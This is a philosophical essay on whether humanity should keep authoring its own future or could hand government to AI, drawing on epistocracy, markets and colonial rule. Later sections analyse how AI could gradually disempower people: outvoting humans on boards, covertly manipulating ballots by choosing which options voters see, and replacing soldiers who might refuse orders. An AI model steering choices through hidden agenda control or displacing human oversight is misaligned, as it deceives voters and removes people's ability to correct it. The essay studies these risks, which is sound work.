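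This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks wisdom entitles an AI to rule, but less so for a people that wants to elect one. Viehoff accepts that voters may prefer the candidate who knows more if the office has authority for other reasons, such as everyone's equal say in filling it. He adds that voters choosing someone for two, four or six years have less to worry about than people designing a constitution for centuries, since different problems will call for different virtues. So his argument gives a reason to avoid permanent handoffs, but doesn't show that people would lose authorship by electing an AI for a single term.

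### Good government by outsiders

Real colonial governments were often brutal, so it is hard to tell how much of our objection to them is to rule by outsiders. To find out, we can imagine a colony whose foreign officials tax fairly, build schools, protect everyone's rights and make better decisions than local politicians would. Many people would still think the colony was entitled to independence. That judgement has nothing to do with AI, so the defender can't have invented it to protect her view of AI, and it is among her best evidence that good government is not enough.

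In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), the political philosopher Anna Stilz compares three explanations of why colonial powers had to leave. One is that they governed unjustly, but this doesn't explain why a benevolent colonial power would have to leave. Another is that their subjects lacked democratic representation. But if a colony of one million people got full voting rights in the parliament of a country of fifty million, they could still lose every vote that mattered to them, and they would still seem to have a claim to independence. Stilz prefers a third explanation, that subject peoples could not affirm their political institutions as their own. People want to help make the institutions they live under, as well as benefit from them.

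The critic can point out that colonial powers usually imposed their rule, whereas a people might choose an AI government. Newfoundland comes close to an example of a chosen handover. It was a self-governing dominion within the British Empire, but by 1933 it was nearly bankrupt, and its legislature asked Britain to suspend its constitution. From 1934 a governor and six appointed commissioners ruled the country. Britain promised to restore self-government once Newfoundland could support itself again and its people asked for it.

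In a referendum in June 1948, about 45 per cent voted to return to self-government, 41 per cent to join Canada and only 14 per cent to keep the commission. Joining Canada won narrowly in a second round. These votes don't prove that Newfoundlanders valued self-government for its own sake, since many had been poor under the commission until the war brought work, and Canada offered generous family allowances. The legislature had also given up its powers without a referendum. But the result doesn't suggest that people who have handed over their government soon stop wanting a say in it.

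On Stilz's account, it would matter a great deal how an AI government came about and whether people could go on affirming it. A people that had built the AI, set its aims and kept reviewing its work might see its government as their own, as no colony could. The AI would also not belong to a foreign people that looked down on them. Their grandchildren would find it harder to see the government as their own. If they could not change it, they would have inherited it much as colonial subjects inherit a governor, and their ancestors' choice would be little comfort.

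Mill's own record is a warning, because he worked for the East India Company for 35 years and thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern peoples he called barbarians, if its aim was to improve them. Few people accept that now, but a superintelligent AI could apply the same reasoning to all of humanity. Unlike the British in India, it really would be more capable than the people it governed.

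Estlund takes the comparison with children further. Most of us think adults may rule children and deny them the vote because children aren't competent enough and excluding them leads to better decisions. He suggests that an adult's right not to be ruled by superiors may have a similar limit. But a gap in competence is probably not sufficient. We don't think someone may interfere in the life of a quite competent person merely because the interferer is even more competent, so there seems to be a level of competence above which a person keeps this right, however competent others are. If so, the critic has to show that we govern ourselves badly enough to need a guardian, not just that an AI would govern better. That claim isn't absurd, given the history of war and the billions of people who have lived under tyrants.

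### A people's moral record

Epistocracy is rule by those who know best. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to it don't apply if the ruler is an AI. This seems plausible for objections to the version in which only educated people vote. Estlund argues that citizens could reasonably suspect such an electorate of being skewed towards certain social groups, which might cancel out the benefits of its education. Others object that epistocracy creates a social hierarchy. But an AI government need not give any group of citizens more votes than another, or place some citizens above the rest.

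Donahue therefore looks for a flaw shared by every kind of epistocracy. His Collective Moral Achievement Objection is that under epistocracy a people has no adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. He means achievement by the people collectively, so it would not be enough for individual citizens to be kind to their neighbours or give to charity.

Britain's abolition of slavery in most of its empire might belong in such a record. More than a million people, many of whom could not vote, signed petitions for it in 1833, and earlier campaigners had given up sugar that enslaved people produced. If a wise AI had decreed abolition, the British could have had the same just law, but they would not have brought it about.

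Elected government need not fail this test, even though most citizens do little more than vote every few years and a single vote almost never changes the result. Groups often achieve things to which many members contributed very little. If a people could achieve something only when most of its members contributed substantially, democracies would achieve almost nothing. In the physics article with 99 authors that Hardwig described, each author did only a fraction of the work, but the discovery still belonged to the group. Elected government also lets people who now do nothing start a campaign, as some of the abolitionists' most active supporters did although they could not vote. Under an AI that would reach the same decision whatever people did, a campaign could not change the result.

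However, much of government, such as setting the formula for car tax, has little to do with moral achievement. An AI could take over much of this administration without depriving anyone of the opportunity Donahue has in mind, so his objection applies mainly to large moral decisions.

These are also the decisions in which a mistake does most harm. British ships carried more than two million Africans into slavery after 1700. If an AI had abolished the trade that year, the British would have lost one of the achievements they are proudest of, but nobody could decently have asked the people on those ships to wait until the British saw for themselves that it was wrong. Enoch's argument about the official and the military strike applies here on a larger scale. Letting a people make its own moral progress seems far too weak a reason to prolong a serious injustice to others. It is a better reason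 when the people harmed by slower progress are also the ones who get the achievement, which may be true of some choices about what humanity should do with its future.

The critic could also say that building a just AI and handing power to it would be humanity's greatest moral achievement. That may be true for the generation that did it. But a record of achievement needs more than one achievement, and later generations would have no more part in this one than people alive today have in Magna Carta.

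Some philosophers think it is a mistake to weigh a people's achievements against the quality of its decisions. Jason Brennan argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that epistocracy is less unjust in itself than universal suffrage, and probably leads to more just results. He compares voters to a jury. Even if jurors found deciding a case valuable, that would not justify letting ignorant and careless jurors convict a defendant. Voters, like jurors, have power over people who never agreed to be subject to their mistakes.

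The comparison is strong where voters harm a minority or foreigners, but weaker where the people who decide also live with the consequences. A competent patient may refuse the better treatment, and a people might likewise choose to make its own decisions and accept that some will be worse. But a people never chooses unanimously, so those who were outvoted would also have to live with the worse decisions.

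Suppose two countries will have identical laws for the next hundred years, but in one the citizens debate the laws and vote on them, while in the other an AI decrees them. Someone who thinks only the quality of decisions counts has no reason to prefer either country, apart from side effects such as how well informed the citizens become. Many people would prefer the first, for what *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) calls a non-instrumental reason, one that doesn't depend on consequences.

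But this preference may be quite weak. If the AI's laws would save a hundred thousand lives a year, many of the same people might move to the second country. Estlund points out that people who value democracy for its own sake, whether because it treats people as equals or because it avoids social hierarchy, must similarly say how much injustice they would accept to keep it. He doubts that an appeal to equality will be enough unless democracy also makes reasonably good decisions.

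### Whether a people can rule itself

Estlund has a more basic doubt about whether collective self-rule exists at all. Many theorists have hoped to show that in a proper democracy nobody is ruled against her will. Estlund calls this a Holy Grail and thinks it won't be found. A citizen lives under laws that other people have mostly chosen, so if she had a right to be subject only to her own will, both democracy and dictatorship would violate it. Democracy is distinctive because the subjection is symmetrical, meaning that nobody has a legal power over another person that the other doesn't also have over them.

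One could try to avoid this by treating the whole people as a single agent that rules itself. Estlund knows of no current philosophical account of democracy that relies on this idea, and he thinks it would not help, because even if such an agent existed and governed itself, its members would still be ruled by something other than themselves. He also argues that a person's claim to a vote is much weaker than her claim to run her own life, because a vote helps to impose laws on others. So the defender can't simply apply to politics the strong reasons people have for choosing their own spouses.

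If nobody has collective self-authorship now, handing government to an AI can't take it away. Anyone defending the wish for humanity to author its own future therefore needs an account of self-authorship that doesn't depend on a group mind or on freedom from other people's power. Symmetry of power provides part of that account. An AI government would have power over everyone, while nobody would have similar power over it. Estlund describes officials from a colonising state as having this kind of one-sided power. The asymmetry is a reason to object to being ruled by an AI, but a person could have that reason without caring who authors humanity's future.

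Another of Estlund's examples comes closer to what she cares about. When a town votes on street names, the voters have power over the result but not over one another, since a street's name doesn't force anyone to do anything. If an AI chose all the names, and chose them well, it would not be subjecting the residents to anything, but they might still feel that the town was a little less theirs, because they would have liked to name the streets together. Naming them together is a modest kind of authorship that requires neither a single collective will nor freedom from one another's power. The participation version of the wish is a wish for much the same thing.

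Most laws, like speed limits, restrict what people may do and cause harm if they are badly chosen. But some of the largest questions about humanity's future may be more like choosing street names. Which languages people keep alive, what memorials they build and which distant planets they explore could matter enormously to them without forcing much on anyone. Even if an AI were far better at preventing wars and famines, that would not give it a reason to take these choices away.

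## Markets and other outcomes that nobody decided

Naming a street or abolishing slavery takes a decision, even if millions of people share in it, but nobody decides what a flat in London costs. The price results from what many buyers, lenders, landlords and builders do, and it affects who can live in the city as much as most laws do. People complain about the price, but few say they have lost control of their lives because nobody chose it. Cities grew and cars spread in much the same way. The critic can therefore point out that people already live with enormous outcomes that humanity never decided on, and ask what remains of the wish for humanity to decide its own future.

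### Results without a designer

In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson describes how people trying to remove inconveniences and gain immediate advantages produce outcomes they had not foreseen. Nations, he says, stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He included governments among these institutions and warned readers not to give the famous lawgivers of antiquity too much credit for their countries' constitutions, so he would have considered Rousseau's lawgiver of superior intelligence mostly a legend.

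The economist Friedrich Hayek shortened Ferguson's phrase for the title of a 1967 essay, *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design*. He complained that since the ancient Greeks, people had divided everything into the natural and the artificial. English fits neither category because it came from people but nobody designed it. In a 1964 essay, reprinted by the Online Library of Liberty in *The Best of the OLL #18*, Hayek gives morals, law, writing, money and the division of labour on which the whole economy rests as further examples.

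Hayek's best-known account of how prices work is in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, and the price goes up. One manufacturer switches to another metal, a second uses less tin, and a third company reopens an old mine, and none of them needs to know why tin is scarce. Hayek argued that no planner could have arranged this, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among people who each know only their own circumstances.

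Servant (2018) argues in *Spontaneous Growth, Use of Reason, and Constitutional Design* that Hayek wanted institutions to grow unplanned within a constitution that people had designed, and that unplanned growth and constitutional design complement each other.

### Markets and the three versions of the wish

Markets fail the direct version because housing prices are important and no human decides them. A buyer decides what to offer for a flat, but she doesn't decide London's house prices, just as a driver going to work doesn't decide to have a traffic jam. Karl Marx accepted the implication, and in the third volume of *Capital* he wanted producers to bring the economy under their collective control instead of letting it rule them as a blind power. Most people who want humanity to author its own future don't want to go that far, and doing so would make them much poorer if Hayek is right about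 scattered knowledge.

A defender could adopt a narrower principle, that if anybody makes an important decision, it should be a human. Markets satisfy this principle, since nobody sets the price, while the AI government still violates it. Many people do seem to feel this way. A family that has to leave its neighbourhood because rents have doubled may be angry, but probably less humiliated than if an official had ordered it to go. Still, the family has to move either way, and the official's decision might have been fairer than the market outcome. The defender would need to explain why it is better for nobody to decide than for a wise AI to do so.

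The final-say version does better, because governments can overrule markets. Britain rationed food from 1940 to 1954, and in February 1942 the US government stopped civilian car production. Most countries forbid the sale of kidneys. But a government that sets a price can't decide how people will respond. If a city caps the rent of a flat at £800 when tenants would pay £1,200, current tenants gain, some landlords sell, and newcomers find fewer flats to rent.

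People also have much less power over markets as a whole than over any single market. The Soviet government tried to suppress most private trade after 1918, but brought much of it back in 1921 because the economy had collapsed. Voters today could legally abolish markets, but they have no working alternative. So on a strict reading of the final-say version, we may already have lost the final say over how we organise the economy.

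Markets fit the participation version best because people's actions can change the outcome, which isn't true with the AI behind Yudkowsky's $250 gift. Nobody planned London's rents, but they result from what people do, as the English language does. If enough Londoners moved to Leeds, London rents would fall, and nothing is set up to push them back up.

But this participation is very unequal. Someone who spends £200,000 a year has roughly ten times as much influence on prices as someone who spends £20,000, and a person who needs insulin but can't afford it has no influence on its price.

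In *Living with the Invisible Hand* (2023), the philosopher Waheed Hussain argues that markets govern people, as states do, and need a similar justification. The philosopher Louis-Philippe Hodgson describes one of Hussain's complaints as being that changes in prices and wages draw people into new patterns of activity in a "judgment-bypassing" way. If programming pays twice as much as nursing, some nurses will retrain without anyone having to convince them that society needs more software and less nursing. Hodgson thinks Hussain would do better to focus on whether anyone can justify the particular powers that a market economy creates. Those powers also matter for self-authorship, since an employer who can move a factory abroad has far more say over a town's future than any of its workers.

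### Whether humanity is in control now

If nobody chose the economy we live in, perhaps humanity has never authored its future, and so AI can't take that authorship away. Chin and colleagues reported a view of this kind, and Estlund's doubts about collective self-rule suggest something similar. Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate the whole economy, states the view most boldly in *The future of AI is already written*. It argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the course of civilisation. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than a ship's captain, and claims that we will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever we choose.

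A company that sells automation has an interest in believing that nobody can stop automation, though the belief could still be true. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can still advance some technologies ahead of others. Nuclear power gives his view some support, since France gets about two thirds of its electricity from it, while Germany, a neighbour with similar wealth and access to the same technology, closed its last reactors in 2023. Humanity as a whole has also changed course at least once. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member of the United Nations has joined, countries almost completely stopped making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though those chemicals were profitable.

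Mechanize could answer that these were decisions about using technologies that people had already invented, and that substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap. But how people use their inventions is a large part of their future. The same technologies were available to North and South Korea after 1953, yet the two countries have had very different histories.

The objection also leaves out degrees of authorship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency as a number between 0, for no meaningful influence, and 1, for strong influence. On this account, people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every part of the systems they rely on, and temporary delegation doesn't amount to disempowerment. Chin and colleagues also deny that human control is all or nothing. If humanity's agency were now 0.3, a handoff that reduced it to 0.05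 would remove most of it. Nobody can measure agency that precisely, but the objection holds only if the present figure is close to zero, and the case of the ozone layer suggests that it isn't. Similarly, a kidnapper takes something from a person even though her genes, parents and schooling also shape most of her life without her consent.

The critic can still say that people with little authorship of their future have little to lose, but the little they have left may be worth the most, as an employee's last free hours may be.

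The defender also has a good answer about markets, because their results still depend on what people want and do. That dependence could end even if markets survived. Suppose companies run by AI came to do nearly all the buying and selling, mostly with one another and for purposes of their own. Prices would still move without anyone designing them, but they would hardly respond if every human being decided to live differently. Ferguson's phrase would then be only half true, because the results would no longer come from human action. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts that technology largely determines history, and gives this loss of human influence as a reason for concern about AI, because governments might stop needing their citizens' work.

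### When nobody chooses the sum

Ferguson adds that communities undergo their greatest revolutions when nobody intends any change. The economist Alfred Kahn gave a small example in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). Passenger trains were once the only reliable way in or out of Ithaca, New York, in bad weather. On ordinary days people went by car, bus or plane, for good reasons, and the railway lost so much money that it stopped running passenger trains. Each traveller had decided only how to make one journey, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted to lose the trains.

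Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20,000 people would each have paid $15 a year, or $300,000 in total, to know that a train would run in a blizzard. If keeping the service would have cost $200,000 a year, it was worth keeping. But the railway could charge only people who travelled, and in fine weather each of the 20,000 was better off driving.

Delegation to AI could similarly add up to an outcome that nobody decided on. A hospital lets an AI decide which patients to see first, a bank lets one approve loans, and a ministry lets one draft its regulations. Each of these may be as sensible as hiring a solicitor. The critic can argue that if every step does more good than harm, all the steps together must too. This holds as long as whoever takes a step counts all the harm it does, and the harm from one step doesn't depend on how many others people have taken. The hospital probably won't count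 the loss to others when it stops training nurses who could have done the job elsewhere. And that loss may be trivial while most hospitals still have such nurses, but serious when the last one gives them up.

The same point is awkward for the defender, since nobody chose the overall result of everyday delegation either. No electorate voted to live in a society where hardly anyone can grow food, set a broken bone or read a statute. People may endorse their own surgeon and solicitor, but few have considered whether they endorse the whole arrangement.

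Outcomes that nobody decided can also arise within one person's life. One user of an AI assistant wrote in 2026 about being tired, asking a phone where to eat, and having a good meal at the restaurant it suggested. Later that week the writer tried to list the decisions of the past few days, including a choice between two suppliers and the rewording of an email, and couldn't clearly tell which they had made and which they had only approved. The proposed explanation is that each success makes the assistant look more reliable and one's own judgement less worth using. People then practise their judgement less, which makes asking again more attractive. On this account, good advice drives the cycle, since bad advice would interrupt it.

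The writer raises everyday delegation as an objection to their own argument. We also rely on maps, calculators, doctors and the friend who knows about wine, and nobody misses being able to read a paper map. Someone who stops agonising over dinner may have more energy for choices that matter. The writer mostly accepts this but still has doubts for two reasons. A general assistant can take over the question of what to do, while a map takes over only navigation. People also find out that a map is bad when they end up in the wrong town, but a good assistant rarely fails clearly enough to teach them anything.

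The writer estimates a chance of about 80 per cent that successful delegation encourages more delegation, but only about 40 per cent that this leads to meaningful long-term disempowerment. Those are one person's guesses from watching their own habits. It is also unclear how much the writer had lost, since a tired person without a phone might have gone wherever a colleague suggested. But a map differs from an assistant that people consult about everything, because someone who relies on a map still has to decide where to go.

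### A model of lost agency

In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, worries about the same process in whole societies. Each decision to delegate might make sense, he says, but millions of them could leave no human really deciding anything. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon built a model for tracking how these decisions add up, which they present in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). The model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

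The model is based on decisive coalitions. In social choice theory, a coalition is decisive for a choice if the group does what the coalition's members want whenever they all agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. On a seven-person board that decides by simple majority, any four members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are 35 such coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

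The paper describes three ways AI could reduce human agency. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer humans take part in decisions. If the seven-member board automates the work of four members and removes them, any two of the remaining three can decide, so the smallest coalition that can make a decision shrinks from four people to two.

In AI enfranchisement, AIs join the group that decides. Suppose all seven people keep their votes and six AIs get one each. Counting only the humans would show no change, but a majority now needs seven of thirteen votes. Of the 1,716 possible groups of seven, only one is entirely human. If the AIs all vote the same way, they need just one person to join them, while the people can outvote them only by agreeing unanimously. With eight AIs on the board, the people could never win without an AI's support.

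In agenda control, AI shapes which options reach the humans who decide. Boudreaux considers this the most subtle of the three, because people don't know about the options an AI has left out.

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which only one minimal coalition is decisive, and it is the same one for every choice. Each member then has a veto, because no group can get its way without all of them, and together they need nobody else's consent. The coalition could be a single AI or three generals. It could also be a whole village that acts only by unanimous agreement, in which case every villager still has a say. The number of coalitions therefore means little unless we know who belongs to them. The model also seems to suit boards and parliaments better than markets, where it is hard to find any coalition that sets the price.

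Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Trends in these could be informative, but a falling override rate is ambiguous. People may stop overriding an AI because they have stopped thinking, or because its recommendations have become very good. If the AI decides well, both may happen at once.

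### Ten options cut to three

Suppose a city has ten plans for its old harbour, including a park, cheap housing and a container port. An AI studies them all and puts three on the ballot. The residents debate these three, and the plan with the most votes wins. Humans cast every vote and the count is honest, but the residents never see the other seven plans.

Suppose residents who knew about all ten plans would rank them from first to tenth, and would always vote for the highest-ranked plan on the ballot. If the AI offers them the three they like best, their favourite wins, as it would in a vote on all ten. But if the AI wants the eighth-ranked plan to win, it can offer that one with the ninth and tenth. By choosing the ballot, the AI can bring about any plan except the two that residents like least. Someone reading the voting records could not tell whether the AI had helped residents or manipulated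 them.

Counting decisive coalitions can miss this too. If the AI cuts ten harbour plans to three and the seven-member board votes on those, any four members can still settle a choice between two plans on the ballot. But ten plans make 45 pairs, and the board can settle only the 3 pairs on the ballot. The AI has already settled another 21 by keeping one plan and dropping the other. The remaining 21 pair two dropped plans and no longer matter. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions, in areas such as democratic government and the military. This board would fully meet such a requirement even though the AI chose the ballot, which is a reason to check the agenda too, as they also recommend.

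The effect grows over time. If a city makes ten decisions with ten options each, and the options don't depend on earlier results, it has 10 billion possible futures. If only three of the ten options reach each ballot, its residents can reach 59,049 of those futures, about six in a million. They would have a real choice every time, and they might well like where they ended up. On the participation version, they would have taken part in making the city's future, but only within a small set of futures that they did not choose.

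People who work with AI already let it generate many of the options. *Atria Dawn* (2026) examined who proposed and who selected the options in AI-assisted projects. For choices of method, the most common pattern was for the AI to propose and a human to select (55.4 per cent of decisions), and humans made the final choice in 85.5 per cent. For goals, humans made the final choice in 93.4 per cent of decisions, and the AI had proposed the option in only 16.9 per cent. This is reassuring for anyone who favours Christiano's division of labour between citizens and experts, but the figures for final choices do not measure the quality of the options that the AI left out.

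### Newspapers, parties and civil servants

No electorate could consider every possible plan for a harbour, so somebody has to shorten the list. Newspaper editors print a few dozen of the day's stories and leave out thousands. In 2022, Conservative members of the British parliament cut eight candidates for party leader to two before ordinary party members could vote, and the winner became prime minister.

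Officials can also manipulate voters by choosing which proposal to put to a vote. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled this in 1978, and later applied their work to school budgets in Oregon. Suppose the typical voter wants the schools to have $100 million, but the schools will get only $70 million if voters reject the school board's proposal. If that voter dislikes a surplus as much as an equal shortfall, they will accept anything up to $130 million. A board that wants as much money as possible can therefore ask for just under $130 million and win a free and fair vote for almost $30 million more than the typical voter wants.

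The critic is right that people already live with agenda control and mostly don't feel that it has taken away their say. The defender can reply that people have many agenda-setters, who leave out different things. Suppose five newspapers each cover three of the ten harbour plans, picked independently at random. The chance that all five leave out a particular plan is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent, so the plan has an 83 per cent chance of appearing somewhere. If one AI picks the same three plans for all five papers, that chance falls to 30 per cent. Real newspapers copy one another and some share an owner, so the plan's real chance is lower than 83 per cent, but a reader who distrusts one paper can usually find another that disagrees with it.

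Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, call the danger a monoculture of advice. They cite early studies in which generative AI improved individuals' work but made different people's work more alike. They don't think this is inevitable, since it depends on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, and how closely people follow them. A city where several quite different AIs each published a shortlist might have a wider choice than a city with a single local newspaper. The defender should object here to a single source of options, which could be human.

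Hussain thinks people are free only if they can see the options in front of them as available for good reasons. This standard applies to shortlists as well as markets. An AI that published all ten harbour plans, with its reasons for dropping seven, could meet it, while a party official who keeps rivals off the ballot does not.

It would also help if people could restore an option the AI had rejected. In Switzerland, 100,000 citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by signing a petition, even if the government and most of parliament oppose it. A city could give its residents a similar power over the AI's shortlist. They would still need time and a reason to use it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that people who supervise a machine under pressure can end up merely endorsing what it proposes. And if the AI had drawn up all ten plans, a petition could restore one of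 the seven it rejected, but could add an eleventh only if somebody in the city could still think of one. Boudreaux tries to keep that ability by setting out his own ideas before he asks an AI anything.

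## Whether it matters that the delegate is human

When a patient lets a surgeon decide where to cut, a client relies on a lawyer, or voters rely on a parliament, the decision is still made by humans. When humanity lets an AI decide, humanity no longer makes the decision. This difference may be what a defender of self-authorship needs to reject premise 3. Even if all eight billion people on earth handed every decision in their lives to somebody else, humanity would still be making all of those decisions. Similarly, a family gets no poorer when one sister lends money to another, but it may when she lends to a stranger.

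The critic can reply that the defender should compare humanity to the patient and the AI to the surgeon, since in both cases an outsider makes the decision. The patient remains the author of her life, so handing a decision to an outsider does not have to end authorship. If the defender insists that humanity is the author only of what human beings decide, she restates the direct version of the wish without giving anyone a reason to share it.

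Keeping decisions in human hands isn't enough for humanity to author its own future either, since rule by one person would not fulfil that wish. Still, the shift from individuals to humanity as a whole weakens the consistency argument. People often delegate to one another, but they have no experience of handing decisions to a mind outside humanity, unless oracles count. We can therefore infer little from their contentment with doctors and lawyers about what they would lose by doing so. The critic has to rely on an analogy between humanity and a single patient, which is weak because a patient usually knows what she wants from an operation, while humanity is still working out what it wants from its future.

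The defender still has to say what human delegates contribute that an AI with equally good judgement would not. Some people think they contribute nothing extra. The American magazine Reason quotes James Hughes, executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, who argues that bureaucracies are in effect algorithms and that automating them "simply removes bureaucrats and paper".

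### A central bank changes its staff

Imagine a central bank with 900 employees. Parliament has told it to keep inflation at 2 per cent, and a committee of nine sets the interest rate. The bank now replaces its staff one by one, including the committee. Over the first few years, foreigners take over every job. Digital copies of people then replace the foreigners. Each copy is a program that reproduces someone's brain so closely that it has that person's memories, character and opinions. Nobody can make such copies yet, but they are useful here because they have a human past without a human body. Finally, AIs replace the copies. Inflation and unemployment are the same throughout, and parliament keeps setting the target.

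Someone who cares only about the final say has little to object to at any step, as long as parliament can still change the target and find other staff. Someone who holds the direct version will object by the end, because interest rates are important. If the committee raises the rate by two percentage points, a person with a £200,000 variable-rate mortgage may pay about £4,000 more a year. But no single job seems to matter much, so someone who holds the direct version can't say that humanity lost control when a particular economist retired. When they should start to object depends on what they think the human staff were contributing.

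### Membership and species

Perhaps what matters is that the staff belong to the group whose authorship is at stake. If that group is the nation, foreign staff would be a problem, though in practice people easily tolerate a few. When Mark Carney, a Canadian, became governor of the Bank of England in 2013, hardly anyone thought Britain had stopped running its own monetary policy. A bank staffed entirely by foreigners might remind people of colonial rule. But if the group is humanity, foreigners belong to it as much as anyone else does.

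The copies are a harder case. If being human means being a living member of a biological species, the copies aren't human, and the objection first applies to them. But a copy of a woman from Leeds remembers going to school there and worries about her mother. It would be odd to say that humanity loses part of its future when the copy sets interest rates, but not when the woman herself does the same work in the next room. If being human instead means having lived a human life, the objection first applies to the AIs. Even then, the critic can say that an AI trained on an enormous amount of human writing might understand ordinary citizens better than many bankers do.

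He can also say that drawing the line at the human species is morally arbitrary. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word "speciesism" for giving less weight to a being's interests because of its species, which he compared to racism. If it is wrong to ignore a pig's pain because of its species, it may also be wrong to reject a decision because an AI made it.

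However, Singer's argument is about whose interests count, and the wish for self-authorship is about who does something. A couple who write their own wedding vows may admit that a poet would write better ones, and they don't think her pain matters less than theirs. Similarly, people can want humanity to choose its own future without thinking that AIs are inferior or that their suffering doesn't matter.

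This answer works less well for decisions that affect outsiders, such as the digital minds for whom Adelstein wants political rights. Calling the future humanity's project can't justify excluding those minds from decisions about their own lives, just as white South Africans couldn't justify apartheid by calling the country theirs. So membership might entitle humans to keep a share in decisions about the future, but it doesn't entitle them to make every decision alone.

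In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the British philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our own species. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. If someone thinks we should weigh the aliens' arguments impartially, Williams suggests asking which side that person is on. This is a powerful response to an argument for exterminating humanity. It is less helpful in deciding whether an AI should run a central bank, because someone on humanity's side might welcome an AI that kept inflation low and people in work.

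Having a human delegate seems neither necessary nor sufficient for humanity to remain the author of its future. Superman, for example, was born on Krypton but grew up on a farm in Kansas. If he voted in American elections and had a job at the Federal Reserve, few people would think that humanity had lost any of its authorship. But humanity would have lost nearly all of it if he ruled the world alone, or if one of his human neighbours did. It probably matters more that the delegate lives under much the same conditions as everyone else and is only one participant among many.

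The critic can use this result, because it allows for AIs that join humanity's project instead of taking it over. An AI that had one vote, lived under the same laws as its neighbours and often lost arguments would be much like Superman at the Federal Reserve. But a handoff would give AIs far more than one vote each.

### What institutions need from people

Kulveit and colleagues suggest a contribution that doesn't depend on belonging to a group. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these systems could not run without people. People steer them deliberately by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems rely on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

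In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Companies pay people for work they need done, and people spend their wages, which gives companies a reason to make what people want. If AIs could do the work more cheaply, people would lose wages and companies would lose much of that reason. A company that insisted on close human supervision would also lose business to faster rivals, so even managers who disliked the change would be under pressure to adopt it.

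Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. They expect something similar if governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies. Culture has also depended on people, because ideas could spread only from one person to another. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear with them. AIs could keep such an ideology going without any human followers.

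Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. In July 1789 many of the French Guards, a regiment stationed in Paris, joined the crowd that took the Bastille. In August 1792 the king's Swiss Guards fired on the crowd that attacked the Tuileries palace. A ruler who expects to use force against his own people has good reason to hire soldiers who don't have relatives in the crowd, which would be true of all AI soldiers.

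Suppose a government orders its central bank to pay secretly for an election campaign, and needs 20 employees to cooperate. If each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If AIs that always obey have taken over 15 of the jobs, the chance falls to about 41 per cent. If the 20 are identical copies of one person, they will probably all refuse or all obey, so the chance is only about 10 per cent, however many copies there are.

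AIs based on a single model would all behave in much the same way, but their developer might train them to refuse illegal orders almost every time. That would make them a better safeguard than human officials, who have often obeyed terrible orders. The public would then depend on the developer to decide what the AIs should refuse.

On this account, the conditions the staff work under matter more than their species. Foreigners who live in the country, spend their wages there and can resign give people almost as much influence as local staff do. Digital copies and AIs give people less influence if they need neither food nor housing, and if the bank can delete one that objects and start a more obedient one. But 900 jobs at one bank make little difference to how much a country needs its people, so the objection is to the bank as one of thousands of institutions making the same change.

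People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. According to *Who's in Charge?*, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs working alone. These teams may win if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. If everyone at the bank signed whatever an AI had drafted, the staff would be entirely human but would contribute very little.

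*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people may lose power, but doubts that everyone will if AI is well aligned. If AIs don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition between easily copied AIs may push wages down to the cost of running an AI, and governments can tax anything above that. People would still have most of the money, so films and books would still have to please them. The essay also doubts that the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could lose power by accident, since they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. It guesses that if alignment is solved, every human losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

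These objections suggest that some people would remain in charge, but they are little comfort to someone who wants humanity as a whole to author its own future. If a few dozen owners and heads of government made the important decisions, those decisions would still be made by humans, but almost everyone else would have lost their influence. If the owners also left most decisions to their AIs, even they might have little influence on the result.

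The essay adds that gradual problems leave time to respond. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company for AI agents, also expects people to respond through politics. On whether such companies would disempower people, it argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could tax the companies to pay for a basic income.

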